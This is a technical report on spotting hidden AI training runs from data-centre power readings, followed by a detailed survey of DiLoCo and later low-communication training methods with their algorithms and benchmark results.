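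### The meter that the tracker needs

Kimpson and colleagues varied the simulated meter to find the slowest one that would work. The tracker needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, which an add-on meter with ten readings a second could easily provide. With one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%. With 20 readings a second but a one-second averaging window, it was 32%, because averaging over one second completely removes a 1 Hz wave, which is in the middle of the search range.

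Two readings a second are too few to measure the frequency of runs with more than one step per second, but the tracker can still recognise them as training. Aliasing makes a peak at 1.5 Hz appear at 0.5 Hz, where it is still inside the search range and still follows a continuous path. Many meters prevent aliasing by filtering out fast variation before they take a reading, and these would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole range.

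The equipment between the chips and the meter also affects detection. The tracker performed almost as well when this equipment removed half of the power swing around the step frequency. When it removed at least 90% of the swing at 1.0–1.2 Hz, the detection rate fell to between 45% and 63%. The effect of the smoothing that grid operators ask for will therefore depend on how much of the swing it removes.

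### What the facility tests leave out

All these facility-level results come from simulated power, and the simulation of inference is less well supported than that of training. Kimpson and colleagues designed it from descriptions of how servers schedule requests and have not compared it with recordings. They deliberately made its fluctuations large so that inference would be hard to tell from training, but they gave it no regular cycle. The 1% false-alarm rate therefore describes the simulation, and an inspector would have to reset the threshold using recordings from the site, taken when no large training run was under way.

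The search range is also narrow. It runs from 0.3 to 1.7 Hz, which corresponds to steps of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, and many runs have longer steps. The most common cycle at the Virginia data centre that Mishra and colleagues describe was 0.2 Hz, below the range, and Parshall found a pulse every 10.1–10.3 seconds in the readings from a fine-tuning job on 16 H100s. Kimpson and colleagues note that an inspector could extend the search to lower frequencies by using longer frames. A 16-second frame contains about five cycles at 0.3 Hz. A frame would have to last 96 seconds to contain as many at 0.05 Hz, and 36 overlapping frames would take half an hour instead of five minutes. Half an hour is short compared with a run that lasts for weeks, but nobody has yet reported how well the tracker performs at these lower frequencies.

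Kimpson and colleagues also say they did not set out to detect runs that abandon synchronous steps. This second limit matters more for low-communication training than the first. Their closest test was a simulated run, labelled asynchronous, whose step frequency drifted widely and whose steps also slipped in time. They tested it with three classifiers that used more features of the trace than the tracker does. One detected every trace, and the other two detected 59% and 47%. The whole load still followed a single irregular cycle, so the test poorly represents a run in which separate groups of chips each follow their own schedule.

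Gargiulo and Kulp, Kimpson and colleagues, and *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* all report that disguising a training run can lower the detection rate but usually makes training slower or learning less efficient.

### Other loads with a regular cycle

The tracker detects a regular schedule rather than training itself, so other loads can trigger it. Kimpson and colleagues tested the same three classifiers on five simulated non-training loads with a similar cycle. The loads included an ordinary program that alternates between heavy and light work, an inference server whose requests arrive in regular waves, and a power controller that swings up and down at 0.4 Hz. Every classifier flagged each of the five loads as training in at least 97% of traces.

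Some of these loads exist in practice. Power management in the A100 that Kimpson and colleagues measured produced its own cycle at 0.31–0.45 Hz whenever the workload varied. This cycle should matter less at a large site, because the controllers in separate chips are not coordinated and their swings largely cancel. Across 10,000 chips, the combined swing would be about 100 times that of one chip, compared with 10,000 times for a synchronous training run.

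Inference that runs in a regular cycle, as in Wang and colleagues' example, is harder to dismiss because it can involve many chips at once. Servers that only run prefill, or that process a large batch of stored questions overnight, may repeat the same passes and transfers in sync. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that inspectors keep a list of the known cycles at each site, as gravitational-wave researchers do for the frequencies their own equipment produces. An inspector would need access to the site's hardware to compile this list.

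Faster sampling helps with some of these cases because a probe on the chip, unlike a facility meter, can pick out the optimizer update. It would not help with a program that carries out every part of a training step and then discards the new weights, because the power trace would be the same as that of real training.

A site may also be allowed to train small models, and the tracker would flag those runs too. The inspector would then have to work out how much computation each run involved, and total energy is a weak guide because the energy used per operation varies widely. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated from measurements on A100s that an inspector with only power readings could, in the worst case, miss hidden computation equal to 1.16 times a machine's declared capacity. With all the additional information they considered, the worst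 case fell to 0.059 times.

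## DiLoCo: many local steps between exchanges

The chips in an ordinary run average their gradients at every step, but researchers have known for decades that a run can average less often. In local stochastic gradient descent (local SGD), several machines start from the same weights and each takes a number of training steps alone. They then average their weights and start again from the result. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) trace the idea to 1993 and list several later reinventions. One is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues proposed in 2017 for training a shared model on mobile phones without collecting the phones' data.

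It was unclear whether local SGD would work for large models. Ortiz and colleagues tested it on image recognition in 2021 and concluded that it struggled at scale, with quality falling at 16 or more machines. In November 2023, Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported better results with language models in *DiLoCo*. Their method, Distributed Low-Communication training (DiLoCo), trains one model on several islands, which are groups of chips with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups.

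### The algorithm

Let θ be the model's weights, M the number of islands and H the number of training steps each island takes between exchanges. One round of DiLoCo goes as follows.

1. Every island copies the shared weights θ.
2. Each island takes H inner steps on its own part of the training text. It uses AdamW, a common version of the Adam optimizer, and ends with weights θₘ.
3. Each island subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The difference, δₘ = θ − θₘ, is its pseudo-gradient. It plays the part of a gradient in the next stage, although it sums up H steps of movement.
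4. The islands average their pseudo-gradients with an all-reduce:

 Δ = (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_M) / M

5. An outer optimizer uses the average to update the shared weights. This is the outer step, and the next round starts from its result.

The outer optimizer is SGD with Nesterov momentum, which adds part of the movement from earlier rounds to the current one. In the form given in *SNOO* (2025), a study of this optimizer, the update is

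b_new = μ · b_old + Δ

θ_new = θ_old − α · (Δ + μ · b_new)

where b is a running total of past pseudo-gradients that starts at zero, μ is the momentum and α is the outer learning rate. Douillard and colleagues settled on μ = 0.9 and α = 0.7.

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00, and two islands move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, and their average is 0.08. Plain averaging would set the weight to 0.92. The outer step instead lowers it by 0.7 × (0.08 + 0.9 × 0.08), or about 0.11, to 0.89, slightly below where either island left it. If the next average is 0.08 again, the weight falls by another 0.15. If the next average is −0.08, because the islands moved the weight back up, it rises by only 0.06.

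Inside an island, the chips can still divide the work as usual, with an all-reduce at every inner step. An island may be a single server or a whole data centre, and different islands can use different types of chip. But every island must finish its H steps before the outer step, so a slow or broken island delays the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) is one of several later variants designed to relax this requirement.

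### Why there are two optimizers

The gradient in an inner step comes from one batch of text, so it is noisy, and its size differs greatly from weight to weight. AdamW compensates by keeping two running averages for every weight and using them to scale that weight's steps. Each island keeps its own running averages from one round to the next. Douillard and colleagues also tried synchronising these averages between islands, but this tripled the data to send without significant improvement.

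An outer step is much less noisy than an inner step because each pseudo-gradient combines hundreds of inner steps. But a run has few outer steps, only 128 in the main DiLoCo experiment, so each must make a lot of progress. Momentum helps by making the steps larger in directions that stay the same from round to round. Douillard and colleagues chose it by testing different optimizers. Plain averaging and Adam both performed poorly as outer optimizers, and Adam was also unstable.

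Khaled, Kale and colleagues later worked out part of the theory in *Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD* (2025). They found that a larger outer learning rate can make up for an inner learning rate that is too small, and that the best outer rate is sometimes above 1. Momentum has a similar effect. With Douillard and colleagues' settings, a pseudo-gradient that stayed the same for many rounds would eventually move the weights by α / (1 − μ) = 7 times its own size in each round.

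### Why copies that drift apart can still be averaged

DiLoCo's islands start every round from identical weights and train on the same task, which helps averaging work. Averaging two models trained from different random weights usually gives a useless model, because the same weight can play a different part in each. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien et al., 2026) compares the outer step with model merging, which combines several fine-tuned versions of one model. Such versions tend to stay in the same basin, a region of possible weights where the loss is low throughout, so their average also tends to have a low loss. Averaging also cancels some of the random error that each island picks up from its particular batches.

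The islands do move apart during a round, and theory gives an idea of what this costs. For local SGD with a separate outer learning rate, Khaled and colleagues prove that the remaining error after R rounds is at most a constant times

D² / (ηαRH) + ησ² · max(α, 1) / M + Lη²σ²H

where D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones, η the inner learning rate, σ² the noise in the gradients and L a measure of how quickly the gradient changes from place to place. More steps reduce the first term, and more islands reduce the second by averaging out noise. The last term is the cost of drift, which grows with H. The proof assumes a loss surface with a single valley, plain SGD as the inner optimizer and islands that draw on the same mix of data. Language model training with AdamW does not meet the first two conditions, so the formula is a guide to which quantities matter and cannot predict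 the loss of a real run.

Its account of drift does fit some measurements. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) gives a related bound in which the squared distance between islands grows in proportion to H, so the distance should grow with the square root of H. When eight islands trained a model of 1.5 billion weights, the largest distance from their average was 65.5 with H = 100, 148.1 with H = 500 and 204.2 with H = 1,000. The square-root rule predicts that the second and third distances will be 2.24 and 3.16 times the first, and they were 2.26 and 3.12 times the first.

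Averaging cancels some useful movement along with the noise. *MuLoCo* (Thérien, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the average pseudo-gradient of several islands with that of a single island using the same overall batch size. The two agreed less as the number of islands rose from 2 to 16. They agreed more when the islands used Muon, a newer optimizer whose steps are more uniform in size, instead of AdamW. Thérien and colleagues suspect that this lost movement is the main reason quality falls with more islands, but they have not shown this.

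### How much data the islands exchange

A model with 10 billion weights at 2 bytes each takes up 20 gigabytes, or 160 gigabits. An island that sent this much after every one-second step would need a 160 Gbit/s link. If it sends the same amount once every 500 steps, the average falls to 0.32 Gbit/s.

DiLoCo's average data rate is low, but in its basic form all the data travels at once and training stops until it arrives. On an idealised 10 Gbit/s link, the exchange takes 16 seconds. With H = 500 local steps of one second each, the chips compute for 500 seconds and then pause for 16, losing about 3% of each 516-second round. In general, the share of time lost is P / (H·T + P), where P is the length of the pause and T is the length of a step.

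| Inner steps per exchange (H) | Data rate averaged over computing time | Time lost to pauses on a 10 Gbit/s link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 Gbit/s | 94% |
| 30 | 5.3 Gbit/s | 35% |
| 100 | 1.6 Gbit/s | 14% |
| 500 | 0.32 Gbit/s | 3.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.16 Gbit/s | 1.6% |

A real pause would be longer, because in a common form of all-reduce each of M participants sends 2(M − 1)/M times the size of the model. With eight islands, each sends 35 gigabytes and the pause lasts 28 seconds. Later variants remove most of the pause by sending the data while training continues.

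The size of an exchange depends on the number of weights, not the number of chips. An island of 16 chips and one of 16,000 would both send a 20-gigabyte pseudo-gradient, although the larger island would finish its H steps much sooner.

Larger models have more data to exchange, but their steps usually take longer too. Charles and colleagues simulated training a model of 405 billion weights with 26-second steps. Ordinary training needed links of 126.5 Gbit/s for the chips to spend half their time computing, while DiLoCo with H = 300 needed 0.7 Gbit/s. Koneputugodage and colleagues simulated eight single-chip islands with connections of 0.1 Gbit/s, about the speed of a home connection. The chips spent 1% of their time computing in ordinary training, compared with 36% in DiLoCo at H = 100 and 85% at H = 1,000.

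### The original experiment

Douillard and colleagues trained models of 60, 150 and 400 million weights, very small even for 2023, on C4, a collection of text from the web. In the main experiment, they trained the 150-million-weight model for 24,000 ordinary steps on one island, then on eight islands for 128 rounds of 500 steps each. They measured quality by perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 15 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens.

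| Method after the first 24,000 steps | Text processed | Training time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One island | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Ordinary training with an eight times larger batch | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo on eight islands, H = 500 | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One island with eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo produced a slightly better model than ordinary training with the larger batch and exchanged results 500 times less often. In the last row, many small steps in sequence produced a better model than DiLoCo with the same computation and text, but took eight times as long. The training times exclude communication.

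The team also varied the main settings:

- With H between 50 and 2,000, less frequent exchanges gave worse results, but the loss of quality was small at first. At H = 1,000, perplexity was 2.9% higher than at H = 50.
- With more islands, perplexity improved from 15.08 on 8 islands to 14.95 on 64 when each island had a random share of the text.
- To make the data unequal, the team sorted the text into clusters of similar documents and gave each island one cluster. The final results were about as good as with random shares.
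- When each island missed half of its exchanges at random, perplexity rose by only 2.1%, even with unequal data.
- When the number of islands changed during training, the final quality depended on the total computation and hardly at all on when it took place.

In the test with more islands, each island took the same number of steps regardless of how many islands there were. 64 islands therefore processed eight times as much text as 8 islands, but perplexity improved by less than 1%. The test does not show that a developer can divide a fixed amount of training among 64 islands without losing quality.

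### Scaling laws up to 10 billion weights

Charles and colleagues made this comparison directly, giving every run 20 tokens of text per weight regardless of the number of islands. They divided each batch among the islands, so with eight islands, each processed an eighth of the batch at every step. They set H to 30 and tuned the batch size and learning rates separately for seven model sizes from 35 million to 2.4 billion weights. They then used the resulting trends to choose settings for models of 4 and 10 billion weights. The table gives the final loss of ordinary training for four of the sizes, and how far DiLoCo's loss was above or below it.

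| Model size | Ordinary training | 1 island | 2 islands | 4 islands | 8 islands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

More islands gave a higher loss at almost every model size, but the penalty shrank as the models grew. Because loss falls slowly with computation, a small percentage increase in loss is equivalent to a much larger percentage cut in computation. According to the trend that Charles and colleagues fitted for ordinary training, a 1.1% higher loss matches that of a model about 11% smaller, trained with about 20% less computation. A 0.3% higher loss corresponds to about 6% less computation.

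DiLoCo with one island has no other island to exchange data with, yet it did better than ordinary training, so the benefit must come from the outer optimizer. A developer could also use that optimizer in a single building. Splitting the 2.4-billion-weight run across eight islands made the result about 1.5% worse than with one island.

Charles and colleagues expected DiLoCo to keep gaining on ordinary training as models grow, but the evidence for this is weaker above 2.4 billion weights. Their fitted curves predict that DiLoCo with four islands will have lower loss than ordinary training above roughly 4 billion weights. At 10 billion weights, DiLoCo's measured loss was still 0.3% higher. The curves had an average error of about 1% on a model size left out of the fit, so they cannot reliably predict such small differences.

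A larger batch lets a developer use more chips at once and train in fewer steps, but beyond some size the model learns less from the same text. Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo tolerated larger batches than ordinary training, and that the best batch size increased with the number of islands. A run could therefore use more chips for a shorter time, even on fast networks. Thérien and colleagues found that this tolerance depends on the inner optimizer. For a model of 3.1 billion weights, DiLoCo's loss rose quickly with larger batches when the islands used AdamW, but stayed low for batches of up to about 8 million tokens when they used Muon.

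Charles and colleagues also varied H from 1 to 300. Exchanging at every step (H = 1) gave the worst results, apparently because momentum works better with infrequent updates. From H = 5 upwards, the loss rose slowly with H, and less so for larger models.

### More islands and longer rounds

Later studies allow comparison across a wider range. Koneputugodage and colleagues reported perplexity, which is converted to loss in the table. All runs used eight islands, and each is compared with ordinary training on the same amount of text.

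| Study | Model size | H | Loss above ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles and colleagues | 550 million | 30 | 1.7% |
| Horoi and colleagues | 512 million | 30 | 1.6% |
| Horoi and colleagues | 178 million | 30 | 2.4% |
| Horoi and colleagues | 178 million | 240 | 4.4% |
| Koneputugodage and colleagues, 30 billion tokens | 1.5 billion | 100 | 1.6% |
| Koneputugodage and colleagues, 10 billion tokens | 1.5 billion | 100 | 2.2% |
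| Koneputugodage and colleagues, 10 billion tokens | 1.5 billion | 500 | 9.0% |
| Koneputugodage and colleagues, 10 billion tokens | 1.5 billion | 1,000 | 16.6% |

With H at 100 or below, the studies found fairly similar penalties of about 2%. The last two rows differ sharply from the original experiment, in which H = 1,000 did little harm. One likely reason is the length of training. Koneputugodage and colleagues used batches of about half a million tokens, so training on 10 billion tokens took about 19,000 steps. With H = 1,000, that meant only 19 outer steps, too few for momentum to build up much. They also started from random weights, gave each island an eighth of the batch and kept the outer settings that Douillard and colleagues had chosen for H = 500. A run of hundreds of thousands of steps would have far more outer steps at the same H.

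The studies also disagree about whether larger models tolerate long rounds better. Charles and colleagues found that they do. Koneputugodage and colleagues found that H = 1,000 did little harm to a model of 160 million weights but clearly hurt models of 600 million and 1.5 billion. But their smallest model was trained on different text, and they did not retune the settings for each size. Thérien and colleagues, who tuned theirs extensively, saw steady improvement with model size for 16 islands, but not for every smaller number of islands. They say differences in data, tuning and the learning-rate schedule may explain why their results differ from those of Charles and colleagues.

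The number of islands has a clearer effect. Horoi and colleagues divided the training of a 178-million-weight model among as many as 128 islands, with H = 30 and the total amount of text fixed. The loss was 4.3% higher than with ordinary training for 16 islands, 10.9% higher for 64 and 16.5% higher for 128. For a 512-million-weight model, the loss with 64 islands was 8.7% higher. A developer with a few large data centres therefore gives up much less quality than a community that contributes hundreds of separate machines, even if the total number of chips is the same.

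Combining the islands' updates better can reduce the penalty. Horoi and colleagues noticed that a few strong directions dominate the average pseudo-gradient, so they evened out the strengths of its directions before the outer step. This cut the penalty for 128 islands from 16.5% to 9.7%. *AutoLoCo* (2026) instead adjusts the time between exchanges during training. It reached a loss of 2.784 with 73 exchanges, compared with 2.802 for standard DiLoCo with 100 exchanges and 2.723 for ordinary training.

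### The nanochat result

Most of these studies measure how well a model predicts text at the end of its main training, before developers train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, tested whether DiLoCo affects this later training. They used nanochat, a small open-source project that covers every stage of building a chatbot. They trained its model of about 550 million weights on eight chips, treating each chip as an island, with H = 100 in the main training and H = 30 afterwards.

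After the main training, DiLoCo's loss was about 0.15–0.20 higher than that of ordinary training. On CORE, a combined score over many tasks, the DiLoCo model reached 0.179 and the ordinary model 0.207. The gap grew during later training. The ordinary model finished with 43.6% correct on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and 33.0% on MMLU, which tests knowledge of many subjects. The DiLoCo model finished with 24.0% and 24.7%, which is no better than guessing, since most of these questions have four possible answers.

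Acker and colleagues also switched the model to ordinary training after DiLoCo's main training, and it still scored 24.7% on ARC-Easy. They suggest, but did not test, that the islands' internal representations of language drift apart during long rounds, and that averaging them leaves a model that predicts text well but is hard to train further.

The result is hard to reconcile with the other studies. Acker and colleagues describe their loss gap as close to earlier findings, but Charles and colleagues measured a gap of only 0.045 for a model of the same size on eight islands, with H = 30. The longer rounds probably do not explain the difference, because Horoi and colleagues found a gap of 0.095 with H = 120 on a model a third of the size, where the penalty should be greater. Acker and colleagues took their settings from published work and did not tune them for nanochat. Their model also learned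 almost nothing from ordinary training afterwards, which is surprising given that its CORE score was only moderately lower. Either drift or a fault in the set-up could produce this pattern.

By contrast, Thérien and colleagues trained a larger model, with 15 billion weights, on 16 islands with Muon as the inner optimizer, and it matched ordinary AdamW training on a set of language benchmarks. Muon is unlikely to explain the difference from nanochat's poor results, since nanochat also uses it for part of the model. The larger model was tested after the main training, though, so the effect of DiLoCo on later fine-tuning remains uncertain. Settling this would require repeating the nanochat comparison with tuned settings and a larger model.

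## Streaming, compressed and asynchronous variants

In basic DiLoCo, all the islands wait for the slowest one and then exchange the whole model at once, and each needs enough memory for a full copy. Later methods relax these limits, and a developer can combine several of these methods in one run.

### Sending the model in pieces

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) makes three changes to the exchange. The first is to divide the model into fragments of three layers each, which the islands exchange in turn. With H = 100 and two fragments, the islands exchange one fragment after steps 100, 200 and 300, and the other after steps 150, 250 and 350. Each fragment still trains for 100 steps between exchanges, so total traffic stays the same, but each burst is half the size. A model with 24 layers has eight fragments, so its peak traffic falls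 by a factor of eight.

The second change lets the islands keep training while a fragment is in transit. An island sends its pseudo-gradient for the fragment, takes d more inner steps and only then applies the outer step. Its own copy of the fragment has changed in the meantime, so it blends the two versions:

θ_new = λ · θ_island + (1 − λ) · θ_shared

With λ = 0.5, the result lies halfway between the island's own weights and the synchronized ones. With λ = 0, the island discards whatever the fragment learned during the delay. In tests on a 500-million-weight model, delays of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%. In a simulation of a 100-billion-weight model, delays beyond five steps brought little further gain in computing time, so Douillard and colleagues recommend a limit of five steps.

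Finally, the islands send each value in 4 bits instead of 16. One bit holds the sign and three hold an exponent, so an island in effect rounds every value to plus or minus a power of two. The receiving island converts the values back to 32 bits before averaging them. The rounding had no visible effect on the loss.

In the earlier example of a 10-billion-weight model, basic DiLoCo stopped the chips for 16 seconds after every 500 steps. With 4-bit values and ten fragments, the islands send 4 gigabits every 50 steps. On the same 10 Gbit/s link, the transfer takes 0.4 seconds, less than one training step, so the chips don't have to wait for it.

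In the main comparison, Douillard and colleagues trained a model with one billion weights on Dolma, an open text dataset. They used H = 100 and a delay of one step.

| Training text | Method | Data exchanged | Estimated time on a 1 Gbit/s link | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 billion tokens | Ordinary | 441 terabytes | 109 hours | 2.67 |
| 25 billion tokens | Streaming DiLoCo | 1.1 terabytes | 0.9 hours | 2.66 |
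| 250 billion tokens | Ordinary | 4,418 terabytes | 1,097 hours | 2.45 |
| 250 billion tokens | Streaming DiLoCo | 11 terabytes | 8.8 hours | 2.45 |

Exchanging each weight once every 100 steps cut traffic by a factor of 100, and the shorter numbers cut it by another factor of 4, for a total reduction of 400 times. Results on question sets were also about equal, although after 250 billion tokens the Streaming DiLoCo model scored 41.9% on ARC-Easy and the ordinary model scored 44.2%.

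Streaming also reduces the memory needed on the AI chips. Basic DiLoCo keeps an extra copy of the weights and the outer momentum, which adds two thirds to the memory needed for the weights and optimizer. A streaming island uses this extra data for only one fragment at a time and can keep the rest in the server's ordinary memory. For a 100-billion-weight model, this cuts the addition on the AI chips from two thirds to about 2%.

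The pause returns if a transfer takes longer than the allowed delay. The islands also still follow a common schedule, and an island that breaks down stops the run. Each island can have its own delay, and the loss rose only slightly when one island waited one step for its update and the other waited up to five, so the method tolerates modest differences in speed. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with two islands, the easiest case for any version of DiLoCo.

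### Sending only the largest changes

An island could send even less data by transmitting only the values that changed most, but Douillard and colleagues found that this raised the loss. Every island starts the next round from the shared weights, so any change it doesn't send is discarded.

Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, solved the problem with error feedback, an older technique in which each machine keeps a record of what it has not yet sent. Their method, SparseLoCo, works as follows:

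1. After H inner steps, the island adds its pseudo-gradient δ to what remains in its record e:

 e = β · e_old + δ

 The factor β, usually 0.95, makes old entries fade slowly.
2. It picks the largest entries of e, positive or negative, and rounds them to 2 bits. These form its message c.
3. It subtracts the message from the record and keeps the remainder for the next round:

 e_new = e − c

4. All islands average their messages and move the shared weights by that average times the outer learning rate. They use no outer momentum.

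Take an island with three weights, A, B and C, that may send only one value per exchange. The table leaves out the rounding.

| Round | Pseudo-gradient (A, B, C) | Record before sending | Value sent | Record afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40, 0.30, −0.10 | 0.40, 0.30, −0.10 | A: 0.40 | 0, 0.30, −0.10 |
| 2 | 0.20, 0.10, −0.10 | 0.20, 0.385, −0.195 | B: 0.385 | 0.20, 0, −0.195 |
| 3 | 0.05, 0.12, −0.10 | 0.24, 0.12, −0.285 | C: −0.285 | 0.24, 0.12, 0 |

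In round 2, the record for B is 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.385. The movement of C is small but steady and is never the largest in a single round, so the island would never send it without the record. The record accumulates C's movement until the island sends it in round 3.

The error-feedback record also serves the purpose of DiLoCo's outer momentum, because past movement in a steady direction keeps contributing to later updates. Sarfi and colleagues tested this on a model with 512 million weights. Removing the outer momentum from DiLoCo raised the loss from 2.760 to 2.868. The loss was 2.761 when each island instead kept its own momentum and deleted the largest quarter of its values after every exchange, much as error feedback does. Keeping the ordinary outer momentum while sending only the largest values worked badly, even with error feedback. Sarfi and colleagues suspect that the momentum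 kept repeating the few large values it received until they dominated the updates.

Each message must also include an address for every value, identifying the weight it belongs to. SparseLoCo keeps these addresses short by dividing the model into blocks of 4,096 weights and picking the largest values within each. An address still takes about 6 to 9 bits after compression, several times as many as the 2-bit value.

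With eight islands, H = 15 and 10 billion tokens, SparseLoCo nearly matched ordinary training:

| Method | Share of values sent | Size of one message | Exchanges | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 1,020 megabytes | 2,445 | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 100% | 512 megabytes | 163 | 2.76 |
| SparseLoCo | 3.12% | 17 megabytes | 163 | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo | 0.78% | 5.5 megabytes | 163 | 2.79 |

Over the whole run, each island's messages total about 2,500 gigabytes in ordinary training, 84 in DiLoCo and 2.8 in SparseLoCo at 3.12%. SparseLoCo's advantage in loss over DiLoCo was smaller for a larger model. With 2 billion weights, 16 islands and H = 50, the loss was 2.36 for SparseLoCo, 2.37 for DiLoCo and 2.34 for ordinary training.

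The method fails if the islands send too little, because useful changes arrive late and partly decayed. It also fails if they send nearly everything, because the record then empties after each exchange and no longer acts as momentum. Rounding to 1 bit instead of 2 raised the loss from 2.70 to 4.79, which amounts to a failed run.

With longer rounds, the islands also need to send a larger share of the model's values in each message. The best share was 3.12% at H = 15 and 25% at H = 100. In a longer run with H = 250, it was 50%, the largest share tested there. All three work out to an average of about 0.2% of the model's values per training step. A developer therefore can't multiply the saving from very long rounds by the saving from very sparse messages. At H = 100, sending 3.12% gave a loss of 2.96, worse than DiLoCo's 2.87.

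SparseLoCo by itself still pauses all the islands together, but only briefly. In a test over the internet with a model of 8 billion weights, the islands trained for about 4.5 minutes and then exchanged results for 12 seconds, so the exchange took about 4% of the time. Each island uploads one small message but downloads every other island's, so downloads grow with the number of islands. Sarfi and colleagues also combined SparseLoCo with streaming. A one-billion-weight model split into three fragments reached the same loss of 2.51 with a third of the peak traffic. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the largest run to use SparseLoCo, which trained a model of 72 billion weights.

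### Letting each island keep its own pace

If the other islands don't wait for a slow one, its update is based on weights the others have already replaced. *HeLoCo* (2026) finds that parts of such a stale update can point against the direction the shared model is moving, and corrects those parts separately. *GeoMesh* (2026) balances work between islands and compresses their updates. It cut training time by 76.5% compared with DiLoCo, while average accuracy on six sets of questions was 0.8% lower, a difference within the margin of error.

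*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, from a Google team, describes the most thoroughly tested method of this kind. The method adds a coordinator, a program that holds the shared weights and performs the outer steps. The coordinator does little arithmetic and runs on ordinary processors, which fail less often than AI chips. The model is divided into 24 fragments, and one is due for an update at every step.

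1. Each island trains without stopping. After every inner step it sends the coordinator a short report of how many steps it has taken, and how many tokens it has processed, since it last received each fragment.
2. When a fragment is due, the coordinator waits until a minimum number of islands have reported. In most of the experiments the minimum was one.
3. If there is time to spare, the coordinator waits a little longer so that more islands can take part. The team calls this the grace window.
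4. The coordinator fetches the fragment from every island that has reported and combines the versions, giving more weight to islands that have done more work.
5. It takes an outer step and sends the new fragment to all islands. Each island replaces its own copy when the fragment arrives and carries on training.

The grace window, in which the coordinator waits for stragglers, has to fit inside the time that the islands spend training anyway. Updates may arrive two steps late, which allows two seconds if a step takes one second. If the minimum number of reports arrives after 0.3 seconds and the exchange needs 0.7 seconds, one second is left, and the coordinator can use part of it for the grace window.

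The weight of an island's contribution is

w = tokens × (tokens / steps)

so it depends on the amount of text and on the size of the batches. Suppose a healthy island processes 24 million tokens in 24 steps. Its weight is 24 × 1 = 24, in units of a million tokens. An island at half the speed completes 12 steps on 12 million tokens and gets a weight of 12. An island that has lost half its chips might complete all 24 steps with batches half the size. It has also processed 12 million tokens, but its weight is only 12 × 0.5 = 6, because smaller batches give noisier updates.

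Simple averaging also becomes a problem as the number of islands grows. The team found that the islands' updates for a fragment are nearly perpendicular to one another, so their average is much shorter than the individual updates. For example, the average of eight perpendicular updates of length 1 has a length of 0.35. The coordinator therefore averages the lengths and directions separately for most of the model. With 16 islands, this raised the average score from 52.7 to 54.5 on text tasks and from 28.2 to 33.6 on image tasks.

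#### Two generations of chip in one run

To test mixed hardware, the team trained a model of 2 billion weights on eight islands. Four used Google's TPU v5p chip and four used another TPU generation, v6e according to Google's announcement. The slowest islands were 18% slower than the fastest, and the team added a further 10% variation in speed. The table gives goodput (the share of the chips' time spent on useful training steps) and the average scores.

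| Rule for the coordinator | Goodput | Text tasks | Image tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight islands | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Go ahead after one report | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Go ahead after one report, with a grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Without the grace window, the coordinator usually combined the shared model with a single island's update, and quality dropped sharply. Islands can keep their own pace, but the method works much better if several contribute to each update. The islands' speeds differed only modestly, so the experiment does not show how well the method would cope with an island that runs at a third of the speed of the others.

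#### Failures and extra chips

The failure tests simulate far more chips than the thousands used in the real runs. The team assumed that each chip fails once a year on average, which means a failure every 26 seconds in a cluster of 1.2 million chips. It reproduced each failure in the real runs by temporarily shrinking the batch or removing islands.

In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, ordinary training had a goodput of 27%, because every failure stopped the whole cluster. A version that drops the broken group of chips and continues with the rest reached 58%. Decoupled DiLoCo with eight islands reached 88%, the same as a single group with an eighth as many chips, because a failure interrupts only the island where it happens.

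The failures did little harm to the model. After a trillion tokens, a 5-billion-parameter model trained with Decoupled DiLoCo under these conditions averaged 69.8 on text tasks and 58.6 on image tasks, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary training without failures.

An island can also join partway through training by copying the weights and optimizer data from another island while the rest continue. In one experiment, training started with four islands and twelve more joined from time to time, so that half of the computation took place with the extra islands present. Decoupled DiLoCo finished in 62% of the original time, compared with 80% for ordinary training with the same extra chips. With only four extra islands, Decoupled DiLoCo took 75% of the original time. Ordinary training took 102%, because sending the model to the new islands and exchanging gradients with them took more time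 than the extra chips saved.

#### Quality and scale

The team compared eight islands with ordinary training at three model sizes. Scores on text tasks were about equal. The 9-billion-weight model, for example, averaged 68.0 with Decoupled DiLoCo and 67.8 without. On image tasks, Decoupled DiLoCo scored 0.8 to 2.1 points lower at every size, though the team described the results as equal. Short training may explain the gap, which disappeared for a 2-billion-weight model when the team increased the text from 26 billion to 1.3 trillion tokens. The method also worked for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

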